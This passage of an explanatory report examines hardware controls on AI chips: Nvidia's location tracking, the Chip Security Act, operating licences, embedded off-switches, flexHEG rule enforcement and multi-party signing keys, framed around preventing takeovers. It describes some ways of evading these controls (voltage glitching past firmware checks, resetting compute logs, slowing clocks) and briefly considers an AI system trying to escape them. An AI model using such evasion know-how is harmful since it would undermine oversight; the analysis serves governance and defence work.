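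Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. It first required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them better access to scarce chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool to prove to the US Commerce Department which chips they had and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

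Even if each of those 100,000 chips were worth three H100s, they would make up only 1.5% of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits. It also hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The rule should make it harder for an established cloud company to lose track of its chips, but a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to care about its standing with Nvidia.

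### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require tracking by law. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or taking inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached banned users. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, to include the act in the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

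Companies could comply with the act through signal-delay checks, site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. Signals from the chip would be the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, found in September that they would also be the cheapest. The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a separate bill on operating licences.

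Chip companies have opposed the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Critics also said that the 180 days it allowed were too few, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. These objections have become less convincing. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, though they never said so in writing. Nvidia has also now told some customers to use its own tracking software.

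Nvidia has also argued that hardly any controlled chips reach China illegally. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that, at the end of 2025, smuggled chips provided about two-thirds as much compute as the chips Chinese companies had bought legally.

The industry's concern about trust is more serious. Foreign customers may not want chips that send data to an American company or government, and some fear that a tracking feature could hide a backdoor. They might buy from Huawei instead. Huawei makes far too little compute to replace Nvidia soon, but buyers who expect to be tracked have a reason to help it grow.

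### Who receives the information

Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act are both meant to enforce American export controls, so the information they produce goes mainly to one government. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses its software, according to Tom's Hardware, but the audits are for the Commerce Department. Neither measure covers chips inside the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute, or chips made by Huawei.

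This helps the United States find chips that smugglers have taken to China, but it does very little to protect anyone from a takeover led by an American. A president who commandeered the country's data centers would know more about the location of foreign compute than foreign governments knew about the president's. The president could also use that information to choose overseas sites to threaten or sabotage. Other countries could still learn something about American compute from satellites and customs records.

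Governments could share the information more evenly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would check that they had done so before renting them the chips. Location checks could also serve several governments, each running its own landmarks and timing a chip's answers separately. However, the chips would have to answer every government's landmarks, and the company that writes the firmware decides whether they do.

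## How controls built into AI chips work

A location check doesn't stop a chip from running, whatever the result. If the chip is in the wrong country, officials still have to reach its owner and get them to stop using it. Other chip-level controls would stop the chip directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls that show outsiders how developers use their chips from controls that enforce rules. Only enforcement gives anyone a new power over a chip's owner, and a usurper might want to capture that power.

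### Verification and enforcement

Verification lets owners prove claims about their chips, for example that none of them has helped train a model above a certain size. The chip signs the evidence, and the owner decides whether to hand it over. A government can punish owners who withhold it, but only with the courts and fines it already has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chips limited to verification would give states no new coercive power. That slightly understates the effect, since a government that knows where every chip is can use its existing powers more precisely.

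Enforcement built into chips lets whoever sets the rules stop work on another continent without the owner's consent, a court order, or help from anyone at the site. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that rule-setters could exert great power with very little effort. Without such controls, a president who wanted to shut down an opponent's data centers would need police and engineers, some of whom might refuse.

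A small change can turn location verification into enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new chips to work only if they attest to their location. The timing would work as it does in ordinary location verification, but whoever ran the landmark servers could disable a chip by not responding to it.

Owners could also restrict themselves through what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, a rule that an owner sets for a fixed period and can't lift early. Rivals can check that the rule is in place, and no outsider gains any power over the chip. But this restrains only owners who are willing to commit, and someone planning a takeover could let the commitment lapse.

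### Operating licences

A government can't reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it a message, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the message. An operating licence avoids this problem by making the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission:

1. The licensing authority writes a message saying how long a chip may run, or how much computation it may do, and signs the message with a private key.
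2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip.
3. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key.
4. The chip measures its own use, and when the licence runs out it stops or slows down.

In a design from RAND, an American research organisation, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the design is similar to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls which features of a processor a customer can use.

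The authority can disable a chip by not renewing its licence, so its power depends on controlling the signing key. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats whoever holds that key as the real governing authority. If the licence check is in firmware, the manufacturer shares this power because it could issue an update that accepts a different key.

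The length of the licence determines how fast the authority can disable chips. If licences last 90 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, an authority that stopped renewing them would disable a third of the chips within a month and all of them within three. With daily licences it could disable every chip within a day, but a fire that stopped the licensing office from issuing renewals could have the same effect.

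Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would let some work continue without a licence. For example, it might always allow small clusters to run, as well as a particular model that the authorities had approved as safe. The ruleset only protects owners if the authorities can't withdraw it, but then the authorities also can't force owners to fix a loophole in it.

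Licensing could be introduced sooner than other kinds of enforcement because firmware can provide a basic version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a design that requires chips to have three common security features: a check of the firmware's signature, a block on returning to older firmware versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power.

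This version is vulnerable to tampering because the owner has the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing the voltage exactly when the chip checks its firmware. The unsigned firmware could leave out the licence check.

Representative Foster's planned bill, due in 2027, would make every advanced chip verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae.

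### Limits on linking chips

Another approach lets each chip run but limits how many can work closely together. In RAND's "Fixed Set" design, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with an authorised group of other chips and much more slowly with everything else. One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the American export-control agency, would keep connections outside the group below 1 GB per second, compared with the 900 GB per second at which an H100 can exchange data with nearby chips.

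A limit like this could make the largest training runs impractical. A group of 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would need more than three years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

Encryption could enforce the limit. In a method Petrie and Aarne describe, each chip looks up the public keys of the chips in its group. It then generates a random key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends that key to the group, encrypted so that only those chips can read it. A chip outside the group can't decrypt the data it receives.

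The manufacturer might set the groups at the factory and have no control over them afterward. Alternatively, an authority might have to approve each new cluster, which would let it block any large project. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and that encrypting the slower link to the rest of the data center would take about 0.5%.

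The main doubt is whether the limit would work for long. Rahman argues that Fixed Set would directly block distributed training, but that depends on how slow the outside connection is. A limit of 1 GB per second is eight times the speed of a gigabit internet connection, and volunteers have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing. Even a strict limit would do little against a usurper who wanted an AI workforce, because copies of a finished model can work without fast links between them.

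### The embedded off-switch

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker only has to defeat that one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block makes its own check and controls a small but essential piece of the chip's work, such as steering data left or right. The blocks work like this:

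1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip collects these numbers, about 10 kB in all, and the owner sends them to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a separate licence for each number and returns them.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block performs. At zero, the block stops doing its part.

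The random numbers prevent an owner from using an old licence again, just as a fresh number prevents someone from replaying an old attestation.

A thief breaking into a computer system generally needs to find only one flaw, but replication forces a chip thief to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If the thief could disable each block safely 99% of the time, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks without an accident would be about 1 in 23,000. Laboratories with the best equipment could still alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips.

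That calculation assumes each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Identical blocks would share any design mistake, so Petrie suggests using several kinds. Some would use different cryptography, and others would work without a random number generator or rely only on a long stored secret.

Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences that every block trusting that key would accept, so adding more blocks wouldn't help. In the main design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the authority couldn't replace it after a theft. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backup copies, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign.

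The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 per block a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the voltage or measure the chip's power use. But even if each block were five times as big, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

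Owners would probably find depending on the authority a greater burden. Every allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a data center recovering from a blackout couldn't do anything until it had new licences. The authority would have the same power as under a firmware licence, but owners would find it much harder to escape. The design is therefore a better defense against smugglers, but it is more dangerous if the authority is part of a plot.

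### flexHEG

The controls described so far can't detect what a chip is computing. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a small computer to each AI chip, or to a group of them, to check the computations against a set of rules. For example, the rules might ban training runs above a certain size or require a safety test at regular intervals during training.

The added computer, called the guarantee processor, keeps a private key for signing statements about what the chip has done. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public and simple enough for rival governments to audit, which would be far harder with a whole AI chip. It would also need enough computing power to repeat a small sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. They suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.

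The guarantee processor's position matters as much as its speed. If it is outside the chip's data path and relies on readings from other components, an attacker may be able to feed it false ones. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put it on the data path, so that all data and instructions pass through it. There it can detect which chips are exchanging data, encrypt outgoing data and block anything that breaks the rules, without having to trust the AI chip.

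The most practical place for these controls may be the network card that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data center, because operators can replace the card without redesigning the chips. But the card can directly monitor only the data that passes through it. It could read the chips' memory to check other activity, though a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

A secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor. One way to detect tampering is to line the enclosure with a fine electrical mesh and measure the current continuously. Cutting the mesh changes the measurement, and the enclosure responds by erasing the private key. It could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

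The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and it needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable the sensors by unplugging it. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break today's best enclosures, although nobody outside those governments knows what it would cost them per chip.

The ruleset has to change as AI does. The guarantee processor accepts a new version only if it carries the required signatures, but an owner who dislikes the new rules could choose not to install them. To prevent this, each chip would also need a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest acceptable version of the rules. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months before the chip stopped, so whoever can change the rules can also switch chips off.

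Who controls the rules on chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) depends on how the chips are set up. The owner could keep control and use flexHEG only for verification, or a single government could take control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for treaties in which no state could rewrite the rules alone.

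Petrie and Aarne think an independent project could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. They guess that data center operators would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. Nobody has built enough of the system to know whether it could meet these targets.

### Adding a chip to a run above the limit

Suppose a ruleset limits training to 10²⁶ operations per model unless the key holders approve more. A developer has 10,000 flexHEG chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run would reach the limit after about 116 days. The developer wants to train for three times as long without approval, so after 110 days it copies the unfinished model to another 10,000 chips and calls the work a new project.

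Under a method that Petrie and Aarne sketch, this is what would happen on one of the new chips:

1. The developer turns the chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The guarantee processor checks that its ruleset is current, generates a new ID for the session and sets its count of operations to zero.
2. The developer lists the other chips in the project. The guarantee processor exchanges encryption keys with theirs, so that they can read each other's data.
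3. The model's weights arrive with a log of the work that went into them, which has an entry for each of the original 10,000 chips. The guarantee processor adds up the entries and gets 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 95% of the limit.
4. The chip begins training. Whenever chips share results, they also share their logs, and each guarantee processor keeps the highest count it has received for every chip.
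5. Less than six days later, the total reaches 10²⁶. The guarantee processor blocks any further training of that model.
6. The developer applies for approval. If enough key holders sign, the guarantee processor verifies their signatures and training resumes. Otherwise the model stays unfinished.

The log lists each chip's work separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, the first could add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips would take only about 30 MB.

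The developer could try to get rid of the log by moving the weights to an ordinary computer and loading them back as if they were new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had vouched for it or had first seen it months earlier. With a three-month wait, a developer who restarted after every 10²⁶ operations would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. The developer could also train several smaller models, each below the limit, and combine them. Petrie and colleagues expect the combination to perform worse than one large model, but they do not have a complete way to prevent this.

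With only an operating licence or embedded off-switch, the new chip could have joined the run as long as its licence was valid. To stop the chip, the authority would have had to find out about the run some other way and refuse to renew the licence.

Even flexHEG would offer much less protection against a usurper who used a finished model. The ruleset could require certain safeguards whenever the model ran, but the chip can't detect what people do with the results. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer network looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

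### How mature the designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. A rating of "requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it.

| Design | Rating, April 2026 | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence in hardware | Requires R&D | Signed firmware; a published firmware design | Protection against owners who tamper with the chip |
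| Cluster limit on the chip | Speculative | Fast links within groups of chips; network cards that encrypt data | A speed limit that stops large training runs but allows other work |
| Embedded off-switch | Requires R&D | A published circuit design | A chip that contains it |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D | A prototype that measures power use | A strong enough enclosure; automatic checks of real AI work |

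Verification is much further along, since Nvidia's customers are already using its tracking tool.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centers companies were planning. That now looks almost impossible. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier training. If manufacturers began today, flexHEG chips would displace the others at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing servers could be faster, perhaps two to four years, but only if the equipment fitted easily.

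### Chips without controls

None of the chips already in data centers has these controls. A firmware update could add a basic licence check to some of them, but owners could refuse to install it. Verification is easier to add to older chips because owners benefit from proving they have followed the rules. Nvidia was exploring ways to extend its location software to two earlier generations of chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

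*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the uncontrolled share of compute would fall as new chips spread. If total capacity kept growing at its recent rate and every new chip had controls, today's chips would make up only 6% of the total after three years.

But there would still be enough old chips to be dangerous. 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, running together at half its peak speed, could complete 10²⁶ operations in six days. People who wanted to avoid the controls would have a strong reason to buy up these chips.

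*The Closing Window* recommends limiting small buyers' direct chip purchases and having them rent chips in large data centers instead, so that governments could still track the hardware. The coverage problem therefore gives governments a reason to concentrate compute now, even if they hope chip-level controls will later make it safe to distribute compute.

A state that can make its own chips can leave the controls out. China can already do this, though Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's. The United States has Intel's factories and legal authority over Nvidia, so it could order uncontrolled chips for its own use while requiring controls on everyone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the approach depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the controls are ready. It also cites a game-theory model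 in which very strict export controls lead a rival to develop its own chips faster. Compulsory off-switches could have the same effect.

This gap makes the controls much weaker against some usurpers than others. Neither the head of a company that buys its chips nor an AI system running on those chips could easily escape the controls. A government with its own factories could build a stock of uncontrolled chips, although this would take time and other countries might notice. Petrie and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to monitor every factory that can make powerful AI chips.

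## Dividing the keys among several parties

Anyone who holds the signing key for an operating licence or a ruleset has power over chips that belong to other people. Several proposals would limit that power by giving keys to multiple governments or other bodies and building chips that obey only messages signed by enough of them. No single key holder could then control the chips with its signature alone. But if many parties must agree before chips stop, they may fail to stop a dangerous AI system in time.

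### How k-of-n signing works

In a k-of-n scheme, *n* parties each have a private key, and at least *k* of them must sign for an action to take effect. Under 3-of-5, for example, any three of the five key holders can act together, but two can't. Each chip stores the *n* matching public keys. When a new rule or licence arrives, the chip checks every signature and accepts the message only if at least *k* different key holders have signed it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing a licensing authority's public key in memory that nobody can alter, so that owners can't substitute their own keys.

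Another method splits a single private key into *n* shares. Any *k* holders can jointly produce one signature without anyone assembling the whole key, and the chip needs only one public key. This would suit the embedded off-switch, whose public key is part of the circuit, because the parties could issue shares to a new member without replacing the chips. But they would have to trust departing members to delete their old shares.

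Key holders also have the power to block an action by refusing to sign. The smallest group that can do this, called the blocking group, has *n* − *k* + 1 members, because if that many refuse, only *k* − 1 are left to sign. Blocking an action takes three refusals under 3-of-5 but only one under 5-of-5.

Suppose each key holder has a 10% chance of going wrong over some period, independently of the others. A usurper might take over the government that holds the key, for example, or honest officials might misjudge a situation. The chance that at least *m* of the *n* key holders go wrong is the sum, for *i* from *m* to *n*, of

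C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* key holders from *n*. Setting *m* to *k* gives the chance that enough of them go wrong to act, and setting it to *n* − *k* + 1 gives the chance that enough go wrong to block. For 2-of-3, both are 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| Scheme | Chance that enough go wrong to act | Size of blocking group | Chance that enough go wrong to block |
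|---|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 1-of-3 | 27% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring every key holder's signature makes wrongful action extremely unlikely, but it also gives each holder a veto, and with five holders, at least one veto is quite likely to end up in the wrong hands. Requiring only a majority keeps the risks of wrongful action and wrongful vetoes low. Adding key holders lowers them further, to 0.09% each when five of nine must sign.

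In reality the two risks would differ. A thief who copies a key can sign with it, but the owner can still sign too, so theft raises only the risk of wrongful action. If a fire destroys a key or an official can't be reached, only the risk of blocking rises.

### When keys fail together

These figures depend heavily on the key holders failing independently. If there were also a 2% chance of a common flaw that exposes all the keys at once, the chance of wrongful action under 3-of-5 would be 2% + 98% × 0.86%, or about 2.8%, more than three times as high as before. Under 5-of-5, it would rise from 0.001% to about 2%. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 would lower the risk only from 2.8% to 2.1%, so removing the flaw would reduce it far more than recruiting four more governments.

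Dividing the keys might not help if all the holders buy the same model of signing device and it has a flaw, or if the chips miscount signatures. The mathematics behind the signatures could also fail. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, recommends in *flexHEG* (2025) that chips include hardware for signatures that would resist quantum computers, because the chips might need them before they wear out. *flexHEG* also sets out other requirements for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

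Key holders can also have political ties. If two of the three in a 2-of-3 scheme always follow the same government, that government can act or block alone, and both risks return to 10%. Three international bodies that depend on one country's funding could have the same problem.

### Signing to restrict and signing to permit

Who can stop the chips depends on what the key holders sign. If they sign new rules, *k* of them can tighten the restrictions, and a blocking group can keep the old rules. If they sign operating licences, it takes *k* of them to keep the chips running, so a blocking group can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

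A high *k* therefore makes it harder to impose new rules but easier to shut chips down. Petrie and colleagues mention both extremes for operating licences. A chip could need a licence from only one of several governments, in which case it stops only if all of them refuse, or from all of them, in which case any one can stop it.

### A start switch for training runs

Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties could share control of the "start switch" for large training runs, so that a chip would begin a job only if every required party had signed it. Within one country, the key holders might be regulators, independent auditors and an international body, and they could also vote on risky inference jobs. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme dangers might justify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes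 shared control among the features that members of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement could require in the most advanced chips.

Sastry and colleagues cite the permissive action link as their precedent. This is a lock on a nuclear weapon that takes several authorised people to open, which makes it much harder for one person to use the weapon by mistake or out of malice.

But permissive action links protect against disobedient subordinates, while a human takeover may come from the top. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the locks don't prevent that. A start switch would restrain a president only if people the president couldn't dismiss or threaten held some of the keys. A regulator and an auditor in the same country might both give in, so at least one key would probably have to be held abroad.

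On an ordinary day, a mistaken refusal would also be more disruptive for AI chips than for nuclear weapons, because developers use the chips all the time and nobody needs the weapons to work. Renting a gigawatt of chips costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so a week's wait for one signature would cost a developer about $190 million to $250 million if the chips stood idle. The cost would usually be lower, because a sensible developer would give the chips other work in the meantime.

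Sastry and colleagues have a broader worry about vetoes. The start switch spreads power by preventing a lone developer from endangering everyone, but it also gives each veto holder enormous power over other people's research. In other policy areas, well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the vetoes' own purposes. A veto holder could also trade its signature for an unrelated favor.

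The key holders would also have to know what they were approving. A signature shows that they agreed to a description of a training run, so the chip would still have to check that the run matched the description. The developer might consider much of the information about the run a trade secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a run would stay below a limit on computation. It would be much harder to prove that the finished model would be safe, because nobody can define "safe" precisely enough.

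A start switch of this kind also works only once per run, so key holders who have already signed can't use it to stop training if testers find something alarming halfway through. They could approve a run in stages, as in the flexHEG example where training stopped at 10²⁶ operations until key holders agreed to more, but each stage would give every veto holder another chance to block the run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no known prototype. Its open questions include what should happen when a key holder doesn't respond. If chips treat silence as refusal, an official's illness can block a run. If they treat it as consent, an attacker can get approval by cutting an honest key holder's communications.

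### Weekly permission for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a way to halt nearly all large-scale AI at once. His *d/acc* (2025) describes how to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Buterin generally favors spreading power, and would use the halt only if making people legally liable for harm their AI causes wasn't enough.

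Industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that needed three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

Buterin's weekly signed message would be the same for every device, so anyone who had a copy could use it. Under Petrie's embedded off-switch, by contrast, each licence is a response to a random number generated by a particular circuit, so the authority can renew one owner's chips and refuse another's. Buterin's three bodies might still try to cheat by publicly refusing to sign while secretly giving a signed message to a favored army. To prevent this, chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain,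 a public ledger that many computers keep, where everyone else could copy them.

Without a fresh random number, a chip would need another way to tell this week's message from last week's, most obviously an internal clock that the owner can't alter. But anyone who could slow the clock to half speed would get two weeks' use from each message.

Buterin values the all-or-nothing rule mainly because it would make exemptions difficult. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules. If each message worked on every chip or none, officials couldn't make an exception for military chips.

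The scheme could also tolerate a fair number of uncontrolled chips. If recent growth continued, today's chips would make up 6% of the world's compute within three years. A halt would then remove about 94%, which is within Buterin's target.

However, the key holders couldn't stop one dangerous project without stopping everyone's. If a single company's model began to misbehave, the key holders would have to choose between ignoring it and shutting down nearly all the world's large-scale AI, including any that hospitals relied on. They might well wait too long to act. Smuggled chips would also keep running, because their owners could download the same message as everyone else.

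A halt that applies equally to every chip would still affect countries unequally. The United States hosts 72% of AI compute, so it would lose far more than a country with 1%. A government with a stock of uncontrolled chips might even gain, because its rivals' chips would stop. Since all three bodies must sign, anyone who captured one of them could threaten the world's AI industry. If each body has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 27%.

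Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap. According to *d/acc*, anything that takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in about five years, so the halt would be useful only if people spent the time improving their defenses.

### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, set different signature requirements for different decisions. The key holders would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a key. The system would work like this:

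1. Every key holder must sign any change to the ruleset.
2. Each version of the ruleset has an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, which the chip tracks with its own clock.
3. If the key holders can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
4. If they neither replace nor extend it, the chips lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset that allows only limited uses.

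Aarne and Petrie require unanimity for new rules because even a rule that applies to everyone can target one state. A majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country used, or threaten to do so until the leading AI country shared its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Weighted voting could also give them one. If a change needed seven of ten votes, any state with four votes could block it.

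Under unanimity, every key holder must consent to a stricter rule, so the least worried one decides whether the system responds to a new danger. The more key holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one is relaxed about the risk. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the most optimistic party gets its way by refusing to act.

Expiry dates force owners to install new rules, but they also let a key holder threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried about a state that has secretly broken the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, let everyone else's chips lock down, and keep using its own.

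Extensions reduce that danger, but they create another. Suppose three states agree on a stricter ruleset, and one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centers. Chips there can't tell that a newer ruleset exists. The number of signatures an extension needs determines which danger is greater. With three key holders, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, the figures are:

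| Signatures needed for an extension | Chance that enough refuse to let the rules expire | Chance that enough sign a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise, but with only three blocs, any two could threaten a lockdown to make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest to which version of the rules they were running and block any return to an older one. A state could get round this by claiming that some chips had been lost in transit and running them at a secret site. Alternatively, each key holder could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor, the small computer that enforces flexHEG rules. The processor would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions for the same period. Aarne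 and Petrie leave the details to future research, but the other key holders would at least need to be sure that no copy of the key had ever existed outside the device.

One could also accept the vetoes. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want AI development to proceed only if every major party consents, since everyone would share the consequences. They think this would be most feasible if chips used for research needed the signatures, while chips serving customers could fall back to the baseline.

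### Limits on what the key holders can do

The baseline ruleset, which might always allow small clusters and models already approved as safe, would limit what the key holders could do even if they all agreed. Disagreement among them would also do less harm. If most ordinary uses could continue after the rules expired, extensions might be unnecessary. States might also accept majority voting on new rules, because an outvoted state could let its chips fall back to the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG.

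A stronger limit is a ratchet, which lets the rules only become looser. The simplest way to build one is to let owners decide whether to install updates, since they would refuse any that gave them fewer options. Someone who captured every key then could not tighten the rules on any existing chip.

Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting a ratchet after a serious AI accident. New chips would begin with a ban on all large workloads, and key holders would add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. But they couldn't withdraw a mistaken exception or force owners to fix a security flaw. As algorithms improved, workloads below the original limit might also become dangerous. A ratchet protects owners from abuse by removing most of the key holders' power to respond to a new danger.

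Dalrymple wants key holders to be able to give up particular powers permanently, for example by promising never to restrict a certain kind of work. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard for the most important promises. Nobody knows how to write a precise, checkable rule that prohibits future rules from unfairly disadvantaging one state.

Two of Dalrymple's other requirements would limit what a thief or usurper could do with captured keys. No update could let the authorities secretly read an owner's data or interfere with the results, though they could still stop computations. The authorities would also have to disclose every policy that could stop a chip.

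Under Dalrymple's design, a quorum of key holders could also change the rules about who holds the keys. One government could start the system and bring in others later without making new chips. This flexibility is risky, though, because under a 3-of-5 rule any three key holders could expel the other two, and a usurper who controlled three for a day could keep control permanently. Changing the key holders should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary decision. But if it required all five, a compromised holder could block its own removal.

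### Fast stops and wrongful stops

If only a few parties can stop the chips, they may be too slow or unwilling to stop a dangerous AI, but if any party can stop them, it can also use that power against a rival. Suppose three states sign operating licences. In normal times, each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign. In a real emergency the evidence is unclear, and each has only a 50% chance of recognising the danger in time.

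| Signatures needed to keep chips running | States that must refuse to stop them | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 87.5% |

The arrangement that best prevents abuse stops the dangerous AI only one time in eight. Better evidence of the danger would help more than any change in the number of signatures required. If each state had a 90% chance of recognising the danger, a rule requiring two refusals to stop the chips would succeed 97% of the time.

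Some people would accept the risk of abuse for the sake of speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Either country would eventually be able to halt the plan's chips at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan. Until that technology was ready, the countries might rely on cruder kill switches. If each government independently had a 10% chance of halting the chips wrongly, the chance of a wrongful halt would be 19%. The risk of abuse would depend heavily on whether a country that used the switch also stopped its own chips.

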